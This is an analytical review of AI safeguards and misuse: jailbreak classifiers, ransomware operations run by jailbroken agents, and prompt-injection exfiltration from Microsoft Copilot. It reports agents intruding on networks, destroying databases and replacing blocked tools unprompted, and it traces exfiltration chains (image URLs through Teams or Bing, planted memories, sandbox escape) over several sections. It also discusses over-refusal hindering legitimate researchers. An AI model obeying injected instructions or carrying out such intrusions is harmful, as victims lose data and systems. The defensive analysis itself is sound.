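A provider may accept many more false alarms when the possible harm is extreme. Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model with classifiers that sent almost all biology queries to a less capable model, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). By August 2026, it had rewritten the rules and retrained the classifier, and these fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, which left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research.

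Retraining a classifier can reduce both missed attacks and false alarms, whereas moving its threshold reduces one by increasing the other. Anthropic said it had checked that the new classifier would still generally catch harmful requests, but it gave no rate for missed attacks. That makes it hard to know how much of the 85% came from greater accuracy and how much from greater leniency.

Deliberately blocking some requests that are probably harmless makes certain jailbreaks less serious. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these blocked requests a safety margin. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests within this margin, a narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. All three would count as successes on a yes-or-no test of whether a jailbreak worked.

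The safety margin in models' refusals also hinders legitimate users, including security teams. Bianco (2026) argues in *The safety penalty* that restrictive models impair these teams' incident response. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), an index published in December, combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of similar but harmless requests that it answers, giving more weight to the refusals. Without the second measure, a model that refused everything would get the highest score.

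### How well the classifiers perform

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that, in the first tests, 86% of advanced jailbreak attempts succeeded against an unprotected Claude model, compared with 4.4% against one with classifiers. The classifiers increased compute use by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. Testers in a public bounty programme still found one universal jailbreak.

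To test the newer designs, Cunningham and colleagues asked people to find a single strategy that would get the model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. AI graders compared each answer, point by point, with the answer of a model without safeguards. An answer counted as harmful if it satisfied at least half as many points as the other model's answer. A strategy that produced harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

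Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final system during an estimated 1,736 hours of testing and about 198,000 attempts. It took 30 hours to find. No strategy produced answers to all eight questions at the required level of detail. The table compares the four designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested, with the older design's added computation set at 100.

| Design | Added computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
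|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system without a probe | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage system with a probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the lower compute overhead, which Anthropic puts at roughly 1% for the final system when protecting Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, but that is relative to the 0.38% in the original tests. Refusals fell by about a third from the older design in the table, and rose slightly from the two designs in between.

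The gain in robustness is less certain because it is based on very few discovered vulnerabilities. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four high-risk vulnerabilities instead of one, a difference that could partly be luck. In a separate test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human testers, the best version of the probe, used alone, let through about 1.4% of attacks. This test is easier than facing a live attacker because recorded attacks cannot adapt to a new defence.

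Automated attacks have done much better than the human testers. Zhu and colleagues ran one called Boundary Point Jailbreaking against Anthropic's deployed classifiers, using 25 harmful biology prompts. Between 92% and 100% of the exchanges got past the classifier, depending on the model, and the attack reduced the models' performance by less than 5%. The bounty results are therefore better evidence of how long human testers need than of how the system would fare against a well-resourced attacker.

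A provider can detect misuse even after the model has answered. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Fable 5 assess the safety of each conversation after responding. It flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. An error rate of 1% would be very high for a system that blocks answers, but it is more tolerable when flags only help decide which conversations people review. Review can lead to an account suspension, but by then the user may already have read the harmful instructions.

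### What classifiers do not cover

Classifiers protect only the subjects and traffic to which a provider applies them. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that in UK AI Security Institute tests, breaking one model's safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. He attributed improvements in resistance to investment in safeguards, not to more capable models. Even a well-protected subject can have gaps. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that for 11 months the company's biological-weapons classifiers did not cover the contractor chats.

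The developer of an open-weight model can put a safety classifier around its own service, but anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own computer without the classifier. Artificial Analysis therefore tests open-weight models without safety classifiers and proprietary models through their makers' own services. Davies reported that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

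GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026) distinguishes measures inside the model from those around its deployment. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data or train the model to refuse, and the effects of both stay in the weights when someone downloads them, unlike monitoring and access control. Refusal training gives weaker protection in this setting, because a person with the weights can undo it with further training.

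A guardrail also prevents little harm if the same information is easy to find elsewhere. An attacker who gets a textbook paragraph from a jailbroken model gains only some convenience. The model helps more if it can adapt a procedure to the available equipment or explain why an attempt failed. Anthropic believes Fable 5 could give a malicious biologist significant uplift, meaning abilities beyond those that other available tools already provided.

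Most tests of jailbroken output do not measure uplift, which is how much the output adds to what an attacker could already do. Cunningham and colleagues compare each answer with an unprotected model's, which shows how much detail the classifiers withheld. To measure uplift, they would have to compare what a person could achieve with the answer against what the same person could achieve with a search engine, a library and the open-weight models already available.

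## Ransomware and other attacks built with a jailbroken model

Malicious code from a chatbot is easier to use than harmful answers on most other dangerous subjects, because a computer carries out the code. Someone who gets weapon instructions still needs materials, equipment and skill to use them. If malicious code fails, the attacker can give the model the error message and get a corrected version, or have an agent test and correct the code by itself.

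An attacker who has written ransomware still has to get into the victim's network, reach the machines that matter and persuade the victim to pay. *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported on a survey of 1,200 IT and security professionals whose organisations had all suffered a successful ransomware attack. To press for payment, attackers had threatened employees' relatives or friends at 37% of the organisations. Fifty-nine per cent of the organisations had paid, although payment does not guarantee that the data comes back.

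### Three things called AI ransomware

The phrase "AI ransomware" covers at least three arrangements:

- A model writes the malicious code before the attack and plays no part afterwards.
- The malware contacts a model while it runs, and the model supplies new code or decisions.
- An AI agent carries out the intrusion. It chooses commands, reads the results and tries again, and the program that finally encrypts the files may be quite ordinary.

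How an attacker uses a model affects what its provider can do. The provider cannot recall malicious code once the user has it, but it can cut off malware's access to the model by closing the account behind it. An agent makes many requests during an intrusion, which gives the provider many chances to notice the attack. But a request to list the accounts on a computer looks the same whether it comes from an intruder or an administrator.

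In *3AM Hits European Schools*, a November 2026 analysis for the security company Bitdefender, Baciu classifies attacks differently. He calls an attack AI-generated if a model writes the malware, AI-assisted if human engineers use AI to work faster, and AI-operated if AI runs the intrusion. He has no separate category for malware that calls a model while it runs, but his first two categories roughly separate criminals who depend on the model from those who could manage without it, which matters for judging uplift.

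### Code written by a model

Anthropic's August 2025 Threat Intelligence Report describes the best-known example, in which a UK-based seller used Claude to develop ransomware and advertised it on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200, depending on the package. The ransomware had strong encryption and several ways of avoiding security software. Anthropic concluded that the seller could not have built or repaired these parts without Claude, and it banned the account.

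Anthropic could see the seller's conversations and advertisements. It inferred that the seller lacked skill from the repeated requests for help, but a competent programmer may ask for the same help to save time. If the inference is right, the seller gained a great deal, because the ransomware would not otherwise have existed. The buyers gained much less, because criminals without programming skills could already rent ransomware from other groups. Anthropic described what the seller built but did not describe a particular jailbreak.

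Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes a larger operation, which the security company found inside a customer's network in May 2026. About a dozen AI agents, coordinated through a commercial coding assistant, wrote malware and tested it against products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft on separate virtual machines. They produced nearly 80 modules and more than 70 techniques for evading detection. The attacker later used the results to deploy ransomware and steal data.

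Sophos did not consider the methods new. The agents seem to have helped mainly through persistence, since they could write a module, check whether a security product caught it and improve it on the next attempt. A safety test that grades a model's answer to a single request for malware would miss most of this advantage.

### Malware that calls a model while it runs

In *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), Raz, Udeshi and colleagues at New York University built a research prototype that carries instructions in ordinary language instead of finished malicious code. While it runs, the program sends these instructions to a language model and executes the code the model returns. It maps the machine, picks out valuable files, steals, encrypts or destroys them, and then writes a ransom note that refers to what it found.

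The model writes new code each time, so two infected machines may run different code. Security software that recognises malware by comparing it with known samples is therefore less effective. Defenders can still look for behaviour that the variants share, such as one program quickly rewriting many files.

The NYU team tested the prototype in personal, business and embedded computing environments. Open-weight models produced working components and carried out the whole attack without human involvement. They correctly flagged between 63% and 96% of the sensitive files, depending on the environment. A complete run used about 23,000 tokens, which would cost about $0.70 at commercial prices.

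The researchers measured how well each stage of the attack worked, not whether a provider's guardrails would have stopped it. Their results also come from a laboratory, where the program did not first have to get past a victim's defences.

In August 2025, the security company ESET found a copy of the prototype that the NYU team had uploaded to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service. ESET named it PromptLock and announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware, though the company had seen no sign of an actual attack. The NYU team then explained that the program was theirs.

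This design gives defenders a chance to detect or block the malware, because it needs access to a model. If the model belongs to a provider, the provider can close the account. If it runs on the attacker's own server, the victim's security staff may notice the traffic. Running it on the victim's computer would avoid both problems, but few ordinary computers can run a capable model quickly.

### JADEPUFFER: an agent that destroyed a database

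*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what Clark's employer, the security company Sysdig, considers the first documented case of agentic ransomware. Clark uses the term for an extortion operation that a language model runs from start to finish. The attacker, whom Sysdig named JADEPUFFER, entered through a known flaw in an internet-facing server running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. The agent searched the server for passwords and keys and looked for other systems it could reach.

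It then attacked its main target, a separate database server. It encrypted all 1,342 settings records of a service that other programs relied on, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It also deleted entire databases. Its code included a comment that a copy of the data existed elsewhere, but Sysdig found no evidence of one.

The agent generated a random encryption key, displayed it once and never stored or sent it, so Clark concluded that even a victim who paid could not recover the settings. A mistake like this can make the damage last longer than it would in a competent attack.

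Sysdig captured the commands, with their timing, but never saw the model. Clark inferred its presence from four kinds of evidence:

- The code contained many remarks explaining the choice of targets, which people rarely write in commands they will use once.
- After a failed login, the attacker sent a working 15-line correction within 31 seconds.
- The attacker read sentences planted in the target system and acted on their meaning, which an ordinary scanning tool would not do.
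- The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is a standard example from developer documentation, so a model may have reproduced it from its training data.

The Bitcoin address is the weakest of these pieces of evidence, as Clark acknowledged, because it also belongs to a working wallet that the operator may control. The other three are good evidence together. A person pasting error messages into a chatbot might make one correction in 31 seconds, but Sysdig recorded more than 600 distinct, purposeful commands in a short period.

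The claim that the agent carried out the attack "from start to finish" is less convincing. The agent logged in to the database server with an administrator's credentials, and Sysdig did not see it steal them from the victim. A person may have supplied the credentials and chosen the target.

Sysdig also did not show that the operator had jailbroken a model. Clark had no access to the agent's configuration or instructions. The operator may have jailbroken a commercial model, used a model retrained to stop refusing, or described the work in a way that never triggered a refusal.

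### 3AM: a person and probably a model

In September 2026, a partner of the 3AM ransomware group attacked a group of UK schools. *37 Machines Encrypted in UK School AI-assisted Ransomware Attack* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the attackers compromised three networks and encrypted 37 machines. *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate* (Coker, 2026) reports that the attackers also took financial data.

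The attacker used only software that comes with Windows, apart from the encryption program and a few public hacking tools. The schools kept separate directories of user accounts, and the attacker moved from the first school to others by linking these directories so that an account from one could log in to another.

Baciu inferred the use of AI mainly from timing. The attacker took 40 to 101 seconds to retry each of nine failed commands, whether the new command differed by one detail or was a complete rewrite. Starting a new task took minutes. Baciu interprets this to mean that a person chose each step and a model handled the retries. The attacker also contacted the schools' backup software in a way that did not match its documentation, a mistake typical of writing from memory.

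This evidence is weaker than Sysdig's. Nine retries are a small sample, and people misremember how software works too. Bitdefender could not examine the attacker's machine, so Baciu could not identify the model or rule out a person copying commands from a chatbot. Without the model or its instructions, he could not tell whether anyone had jailbroken it. His evidence concerns the commands used in the intrusion and does not suggest that AI wrote the program that encrypted the machines.

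### Operation Snowball: a documented jailbreak

Operation Snowball involved data theft without ransomware, but the evidence about the model is much better. Mascellino (2026), in *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom*, reported that researchers at Malbear Labs found the attacker's working files in an unprotected online directory. The files included more than 70 session transcripts, reports written by the AI agent and a jailbreak prompt of about 78,000 characters. The agent ran on DeepSeek Flash, a Chinese model, and the transcripts contained no refusals.

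For more than two weeks, the agent attacked a European telecommunications company and 13 organisations that used its data centre and cloud services. The human operator, writing in Chinese, sent short messages telling it to continue or stop. The operator also chose part of the network as a target and put three machines off limits. When security software blocked one of the agent's tools, the agent wrote a replacement without being told to.

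The transcripts show the agent extracting dozens of sets of login details, private keys and a healthcare organisation's account directory. The agent also reported access to billing records and what Malbear described as millions of patient records. These larger claims need more caution because an agent can misread or exaggerate its own results. Malbear did not say whether it had checked these claims with any victim, how much data left the network or whether the agent had breached all 13 organisations.

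Even here, the effect of the jailbreak is uncertain. DeepSeek Flash did not refuse when given the jailbreak prompt, but it might have carried out some of the same tasks without it. Finding out would require testing the model on the same tasks with and without the prompt.

### What attackers gain from agents

A case from November 2026 suggests that an agent can make up for an attacker's lack of skill. ThreatRoundup's *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn’t* describes how a French-speaking operator, whom the security company SOCRadar calls BabidiGhost, attacked more than 50 targets in nine days. The agent, which no longer refused requests, wrote the attack tools. The operator stole an insurer's customer database and files from 13 town halls, even though he had trouble finding the agent's output on his own server.

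The agent supplied technical knowledge, but the operator directed it constantly. He gave it 1,801 orders in plain language, or about 200 a day, whereas the messages in Operation Snowball were only occasional.

Agents also let one person attack more targets and work faster. Acronis' *BOSSAI*, another November report, describes one operator who used 12 agents against organisations in 11 countries, including emergency services in Taiwan. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) describes an intrusion that Microsoft linked to a tool called CyberStrikeAI. The attacker accessed an internet provider's subscriber records and planted hidden remote-control programs on three servers within 13 minutes.

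Few of these attacks needed an unusually capable model. JADEPUFFER and BabidiGhost exploited flaws that the software's makers had already patched, and the patient database in Operation Snowball reportedly still had its default password. Clark expects agents to make old flaws more dangerous, because trying a long list of them against neglected systems now costs an attacker almost nothing.

### When no guardrail has to fail

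Microsoft lists ransomware among the possible consequences of a jailbreak, but an attacker doesn't always need a jailbreak to get a model's help. For example, an intruder might ask for help linking two account directories, which is normal work for a network administrator. A model that helps may not have broken any rule it could apply, because nothing in the request reveals the crime. Making the model more resistant to jailbreaks would not prevent this kind of help.

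Sometimes the attacker does have to deceive the model. In November 2025, Anthropic disrupted a state-sponsored espionage operation that had used Claude Code, its coding agent, against targets around the world. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the attacker manipulated the agent into attempting intrusions. The agent ran commands, exploited weaknesses, stole credentials and made tactical decisions, with human involvement only at a few key moments. This fits the definition of a jailbreak well because the attacker misled a model that had guardrails against such work.

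An attacker can get much the same help without a jailbreak by retraining an open-weight model to remove its refusals. Retraining changes the model itself, while a jailbreak is an input to the model, but news reports often call both kinds of model "jailbroken". A provider can train its next model to resist a jailbreak prompt, but it cannot repair a copy that someone else has altered.

### What 832 banned accounts show

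*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is the best evidence of what most attackers want from a model, which is hard to learn from individual cases. The Anthropic team matched the activity of 832 Claude accounts with ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques that the non-profit MITRE maintains.

The sample is not random. Automated safeguards and Anthropic's investigators had identified the accounts, and the company had banned them for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The team chose only banned accounts with enough detail to identify the techniques. The study therefore leaves out attackers whom Anthropic never noticed, those who used other companies' models and those whose accounts contained too little to analyse. An account banned after one request would probably fall into the last group, so the sample may overrepresent people who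 used Claude heavily.

Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67%) used Claude to develop malware, and 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, moving from one compromised machine to others on the same network. So attackers in the sample used Claude mostly to prepare tools, and much less often to work inside a victim's network as the agents in Operation Snowball and JADEPUFFER did.

The team also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of measures of the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. Because the team added these measures instead of multiplying them, a zero for impact does not reduce the whole score to zero. Someone who builds working malware can therefore score fairly high even if no victim is known. A high score indicates a worrying case, but not necessarily a successful attack.

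The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The team acknowledged that better detection may have contributed to the rise. If Anthropic became better at finding dangerous users, the share would rise even without any change in attackers. The team also concluded that more attackers were using AI, but a change in shares within a selected sample cannot establish that.

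The techniques changed in the same direction, which makes the rise somewhat more credible. Use of Claude to find accounts inside a compromised network rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. The 54 accounts involved in lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall. This difference may partly reflect the scoring method, which weights such activities heavily.

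Anthropic reported that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, a surprisingly small difference. Security teams have often treated a wide range of techniques as a sign of an experienced group, but that assumption no longer seems safe. The espionage operation used 30 techniques, no more than some low-risk accounts, but received the maximum risk score of 100. It stood out because its software let Claude connect many stages of an attack with little human help.

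### What "linked to AI" counts

Surveys of victims give much higher figures for AI's role in ransomware. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*, from October 2026, used the nine-country survey by the security company Semperis that Pogorelec had also reported on. The 84% is a share of attacks in the headline but a share of surveyed victims in the article's opening sentence.

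The share of organisations hit by AI-linked ransomware is not the same as the share of attacks that were AI-linked. Pogorelec reported that 69% of the organisations had suffered several successful attacks within a year. A company hit five times might count as a victim of AI-linked ransomware because of only one of those attacks.

"Linked" is also broad. In Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report*, the 84% covers attacks that "weaponized AI in some way". More specifically, 40% of respondents were victims of an AI-based ransomware attack, and 44% said that attackers had exploited the respondents' own AI agents or systems. These add up to 84%, but Semperis does not explain whether it calculated the total that way. If it did, more than half of the 84% consists of attacks on the victims' AI systems, which need not involve a model that writes malware or carries out an intrusion.

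Victims also have little way of knowing what the attacker used. Bitdefender analysed the 3AM intrusion command by command and still could not identify a model. An IT manager who receives a well-written phishing email has even less evidence. The survey can measure how many victims believe AI was involved, but not how many attacks involved a jailbreak.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* reported that in another 2026 survey, 65% of victims thought AI had made the attack more effective by helping criminals write more convincing phishing emails, impersonate people and steal credentials. Most of this help is persuasive writing, which a model can provide without writing any ransomware.

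In October 2025, researchers at MIT Sloan and the company Safe Security had similarly claimed that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks. Security experts objected that hype and sponsored research were distorting people's understanding of the threat (Gooding, 2025, *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*).

### Blocking, monitoring and verified access

Providers cannot block every request about hacking, because defenders also need to find weaknesses and study malware. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic's most capable models have real-time safeguards that block prohibited activities such as ransomware development and mass data theft. Approved security professionals can continue riskier work that has both offensive and defensive uses through a Cyber Verification Program. A jailbreak that stays within Claude Fable 5's safety margin might unlock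 only a routine security check.

Blocking works best when a single request makes its purpose clear. It is less effective when an attacker divides an operation into ordinary-looking tasks, so providers also monitor each user's activity over time. A request to list user accounts is weak evidence of an attack by itself, but it becomes suspicious when the same person has just asked how to hide a program from security software. Anthropic is developing ways to detect agents that carry out many steps of an attack by themselves.

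Monitoring has to catch the attacker early to prevent much harm. The operation at the internet provider compromised three servers in 13 minutes. A ban an hour later would not have helped the victim, though it would have kept the attacker from using the same account for the next operation. An attacker can get around a ban by opening another account or using a stolen one. JADEPUFFER's agent searched the Langflow server for keys to services from OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers. Requests an attacker made with such a key would appear to come from its owner.

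As Bianco argued, strict blocking can slow down security teams during an incident. Verified access reduces this problem, but it suits established security companies better than a school's only IT technician, who may not have heard of the programme before a ransomware attack. Verification confirms who someone is only at the time of approval. That person could later misuse the access or have the account stolen, so verified accounts still need monitoring.

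### Attackers who switch to open models

None of these measures apply to an open-weight model on an attacker's own computer. Critics can therefore argue that strict safeguards inconvenience defenders while attackers switch to open-weight models. The NYU prototype supports this objection, because open-weight models were good enough to run a complete ransomware attack in the laboratory in 2025. Operation Snowball and BabidiGhost also show attackers getting useful work from agents that did not refuse.

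Yet many attackers have not switched. Biasini and the security group Cisco Talos collected prompt logs from attackers' machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini (*Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, 2026). The operation Sophos found also relied on a commercial coding assistant, and all 832 accounts in Anthropic's study used Claude. Attackers presumably find these products better or more convenient, so losing access hinders them somewhat.

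The available cases are a poor guide to how many attackers prefer each kind of model. Providers can search their own records for misuse, but nobody has comparable records for models run on private computers. Investigators learned the details of Operation Snowball and BabidiGhost only because the operators left their files open to the internet. More careful attackers using open models would be much harder to count.

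The objection is strongest for attacks on neglected systems. If a target has an old flaw or a default password, an open model may work about as well as the best commercial one, and safeguards on the commercial model will prevent little harm. Safeguards matter more when an attack needs abilities that open models lack, such as finding an unknown flaw in well-maintained software. The commercial model's advantage lasts only until an open model gains the same ability, but in the meantime defenders with verified access can use the commercial model to find and fix the flaw first.

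## Data exfiltration through an AI assistant

In Operation Snowball, the attacker controlled the agent that took the data. An attacker can also use the victim's own assistant. It can already read the victim's email, files and calendar, so the attacker needs no password or malicious software.

Data exfiltration, in the narrow sense used here, occurs when the victim's own assistant, acting with the victim's permissions, sends data to someone who is not entitled to it. Access alone does not count as exfiltration, because an attacker learns nothing if the assistant quotes a confidential file only to the file's owner.

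Extraction of training data is different because the data comes from the model itself. A user gets the model to repeat something it memorised during training, such as a stranger's address, so limiting the assistant's access to mailboxes would not prevent this. Disclosure of the operator's instructions is also separate because it exposes nobody's private files. Several companies do not count it as a vulnerability.

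### Three conditions for theft

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that an assistant is open to this kind of theft when it combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker can get in front of the model
- a way to communicate externally that could carry data to the attacker

An attacker can steal data through an assistant that reads a user's incoming mail and can load images from the web. The theft fails if the mailbox holds nothing private, even if the assistant follows the attacker's instructions. It also fails if the assistant reads only documents that the user wrote, because the attacker then has no way to give it instructions. If the assistant cannot contact any outside server, it may obey the attacker and collect every password in the mailbox, but the passwords stay in the conversation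 with the user.

These arguments have an advantage over filters that try to detect attacks because they don't depend on how often the model obeys injected instructions. Willison is suspicious of products marketed as catching 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who sent 50 differently worded emails would have a 92% chance of at least one success.

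Removing one condition stops data theft but not every other kind of harm. An assistant that cannot send data out can still delete a file or give its user a false summary.

A tool that loads an image, calls an online service or even just shows the user a link to click can carry data out. In May 2026, Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, whose agents could email the user's own inbox without approval. Such an email could contain external images, so opening it contacted the attacker's server. It could also leak links that let anyone download the user's files without logging in.

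A single tool can meet all three conditions. Willison gives the example of a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. An attacker could post a public comment for the agent to read, and the agent could then read the user's private code and publish it. Users can also combine the three conditions by connecting several tools that are each harmless alone.

An email assistant is useless if it can't access email or ignores incoming mail, so its ability to send data out is the easiest of the conditions for exfiltration to remove. In Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger calls this the only part of the system where enforcement is realistic.

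### EchoLeak, stage by stage

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant in Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found that an outsider could take confidential data from it by sending one email. They called the attack EchoLeak, and the flaw it exploited is listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct how the attack got past a series of safeguards.

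The attacker had no account at the victim's organisation and could not query Copilot directly. The victim was an employee who used Copilot for ordinary work.

The attack started with an email containing instructions for Copilot. Microsoft filtered inputs with a classifier that looked for such instructions, but the email read like a normal business request to its human recipient, and the classifier let it through.

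The email had no effect until the employee asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot then searched for relevant material, found the email and placed it in the model's input with the organisation's internal files. Aim Labs used the term "LLM Scope Violation" for this loss of the boundary between a stranger's text and confidential data. No access control failed, because the employee was allowed to read both the email and the files. The email also contained an instruction not to mention it, so the answer did not show the employee where the instructions had come from.

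Copilot could not send email by itself, so the attacker instructed it to write a web address on the attacker's server that included the confidential data. Servers normally record every address requested, so the attacker would only have to read the server's log. Microsoft had a filter that removed external links from Copilot's answers, but it recognised only one of two common ways of writing them and failed when Copilot used the other.

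At this point the employee would still have had to click the link. The researchers avoided this by having Copilot present the address as an image, which the browser tries to load as soon as it displays the answer. The flaw was that text from the model could trigger a network request without any action by the user.

The one remaining safeguard was the content security policy, a browser-enforced list of the domains from which a web page may load images and other material. The attacker's server was not on Copilot's list, but a Microsoft Teams service was, and that service would fetch other addresses on request. The browser contacted the Teams service, as the policy allowed, and the service contacted the attacker's server with the stolen data in the address.

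Microsoft began work on a fix in the spring and finished it in May 2025, before the attack became public on 11 June. The fix was made on Microsoft's own servers, so customers did not have to install anything. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked link format from incoming external content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's outside communication in some contexts. For the retrieval stage, Reddy and Gujral recommend never putting external email and internal documents in the same input. They also recommend a stricter content security policy, which would have stopped the final request.

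Reddy and Gujral go too far when they describe EchoLeak as the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system, and say such attacks had previously been largely theoretical. EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers, with no known victims, and Willison lists similar demonstrations against commercial products going back to ChatGPT in April 2023. Rehberger also reported a no-click version to OpenAI and Microsoft that year. Microsoft responded in May 2023 with a content security policy for its Bing chatbot, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. Two years later, the EchoLeak researchers got around the same type of safeguard.

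### Whether the weakness returned

Rehberger found another way to get data out of Copilot in October 2025, after Microsoft added a feature that displayed web pages inside Copilot's answers. The feature removed images from these pages but still loaded fonts from outside servers. In his demonstration, a user opened a shared Word document containing hidden instructions and typed a greeting to Copilot. Copilot found an email and put its contents into the address of a font, which the browser then requested. Microsoft finished fixing this in March 2026.

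Rehberger also found that the content security policy varied between the websites and programs that hosted Copilot. Some policies allowed many domains, including a large group of addresses that Microsoft's customers control. Copilot may therefore have little protection on some pages, even if it is protected on others.

In SearchLeak, which Varonis disclosed in June 2026, the instructions arrived in a link. The search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise accepted a query in its web address (Taler, 2026). The page was meant for searches, but Copilot also followed instructions in the query. An attacker could send a link to a genuine Microsoft page, and one click made Copilot search the victim's mailbox and put an email's subject line into the address of an image.

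Microsoft's safeguard turned such images into harmless text, but only after Copilot had finished its answer. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image by then. As with EchoLeak, the content security policy would have blocked a direct request to the attacker's server, so the request went through a permitted Microsoft service, in this case Bing's image search, which fetches a picture from any address it receives.

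Taler points out that every stage was necessary. Without the link, the attacker could not have put an image into the answer. If the safeguard had run earlier, the browser would not have requested the image, and if Bing had not fetched outside addresses, the data would not have reached the attacker. Subject lines often contain security codes, and The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* notes that these can remain valid for several minutes. Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-42824, on its own servers.

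Researchers at the same company also found CoSnitch, which affected the consumer version of Copilot. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes how they asked Copilot why a link could not make it run a prompt automatically. Copilot's explanations revealed an undocumented setting that, when added to a link, made Copilot run the prompt automatically.

Clicking the link was then enough to run the attacker's prompt with access to any service the victim had connected, such as Gmail or Google Drive. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password. Because Copilot can open and summarise web pages, the researchers could extract data by having it open an address that contained the stolen text. Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 18 August 2026. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* lists the flaw as CVE-2026-24301.

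CoSnitch also included a way to plant lasting instructions. If a user asked Copilot to summarise a web page with hidden text, the text could alter the memory that Copilot keeps between conversations. Changing the password did not undo this, because the altered memory did not depend on the login. Altering the memory is a loss of integrity, but it can lead to repeated data theft. Rehberger had shown with Microsoft 365 Copilot that a planted memory could leak any password the user mentioned in later conversations. Microsoft reported that problem fixed in December 2025.

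*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot on 3 December 2026. Simonovich works at Cato Networks, which had bought Aim Security, so ReLeak came from the team that found EchoLeak. As before, the attacker sent an email, and Copilot read it when the victim asked an ordinary question, even if the victim had never opened the email.

*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes the three ways the researchers got data out of Copilot. The first used an image that Bing fetched, much as in SearchLeak. The second had Copilot save an office document containing a link with confidential data in it, and Microsoft's own systems followed the link when they processed the file. The third had Copilot run programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no network access, but the researchers got past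 the restriction and sent data directly to an outside server.

| Attack | Source of the instructions | What the victim had to do | How the data left | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | Ask Copilot a question | Image, through Teams | May 2025 |
| Rehberger's font attack | Shared document | Write anything to Copilot | Font in a displayed page | March 2026 |
| SearchLeak | Link | Click once | Image, through Bing | June 2026 |
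| CoSnitch | Link | Click once | Web page that Copilot opened | August 2026 |
| ReLeak, code | Email | Ask Copilot a question | Program in the sandbox | September 2026 |
| ReLeak, files | Email | Ask Copilot a question | Link in a saved document | November 2026 |
| ReLeak, images | Email | Ask Copilot a question | Image, through Bing | November 2026 |

Every attack exploited the same weakness, which was that Copilot followed instructions written by an attacker. Each time, Microsoft's fix closed only the route the attacker had used to send data out. Microsoft's defences against injected instructions blocked none of the three ReLeak attacks. Bing was used again in the findings Cato reported between 29 July and 20 August, after Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak, so the earlier fix had probably closed one route through Bing without preventing others.

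The table does not rank Microsoft against its competitors. Researchers study Copilot closely because so many organisations use it, and Willison lists similar flaws in products from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Slack and others. Copilot also changed during this period. Displayed web pages, saved documents and programs each gave attackers an exfiltration route that had not existed, or had not mattered, when Microsoft fixed EchoLeak.

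### Known exploitation

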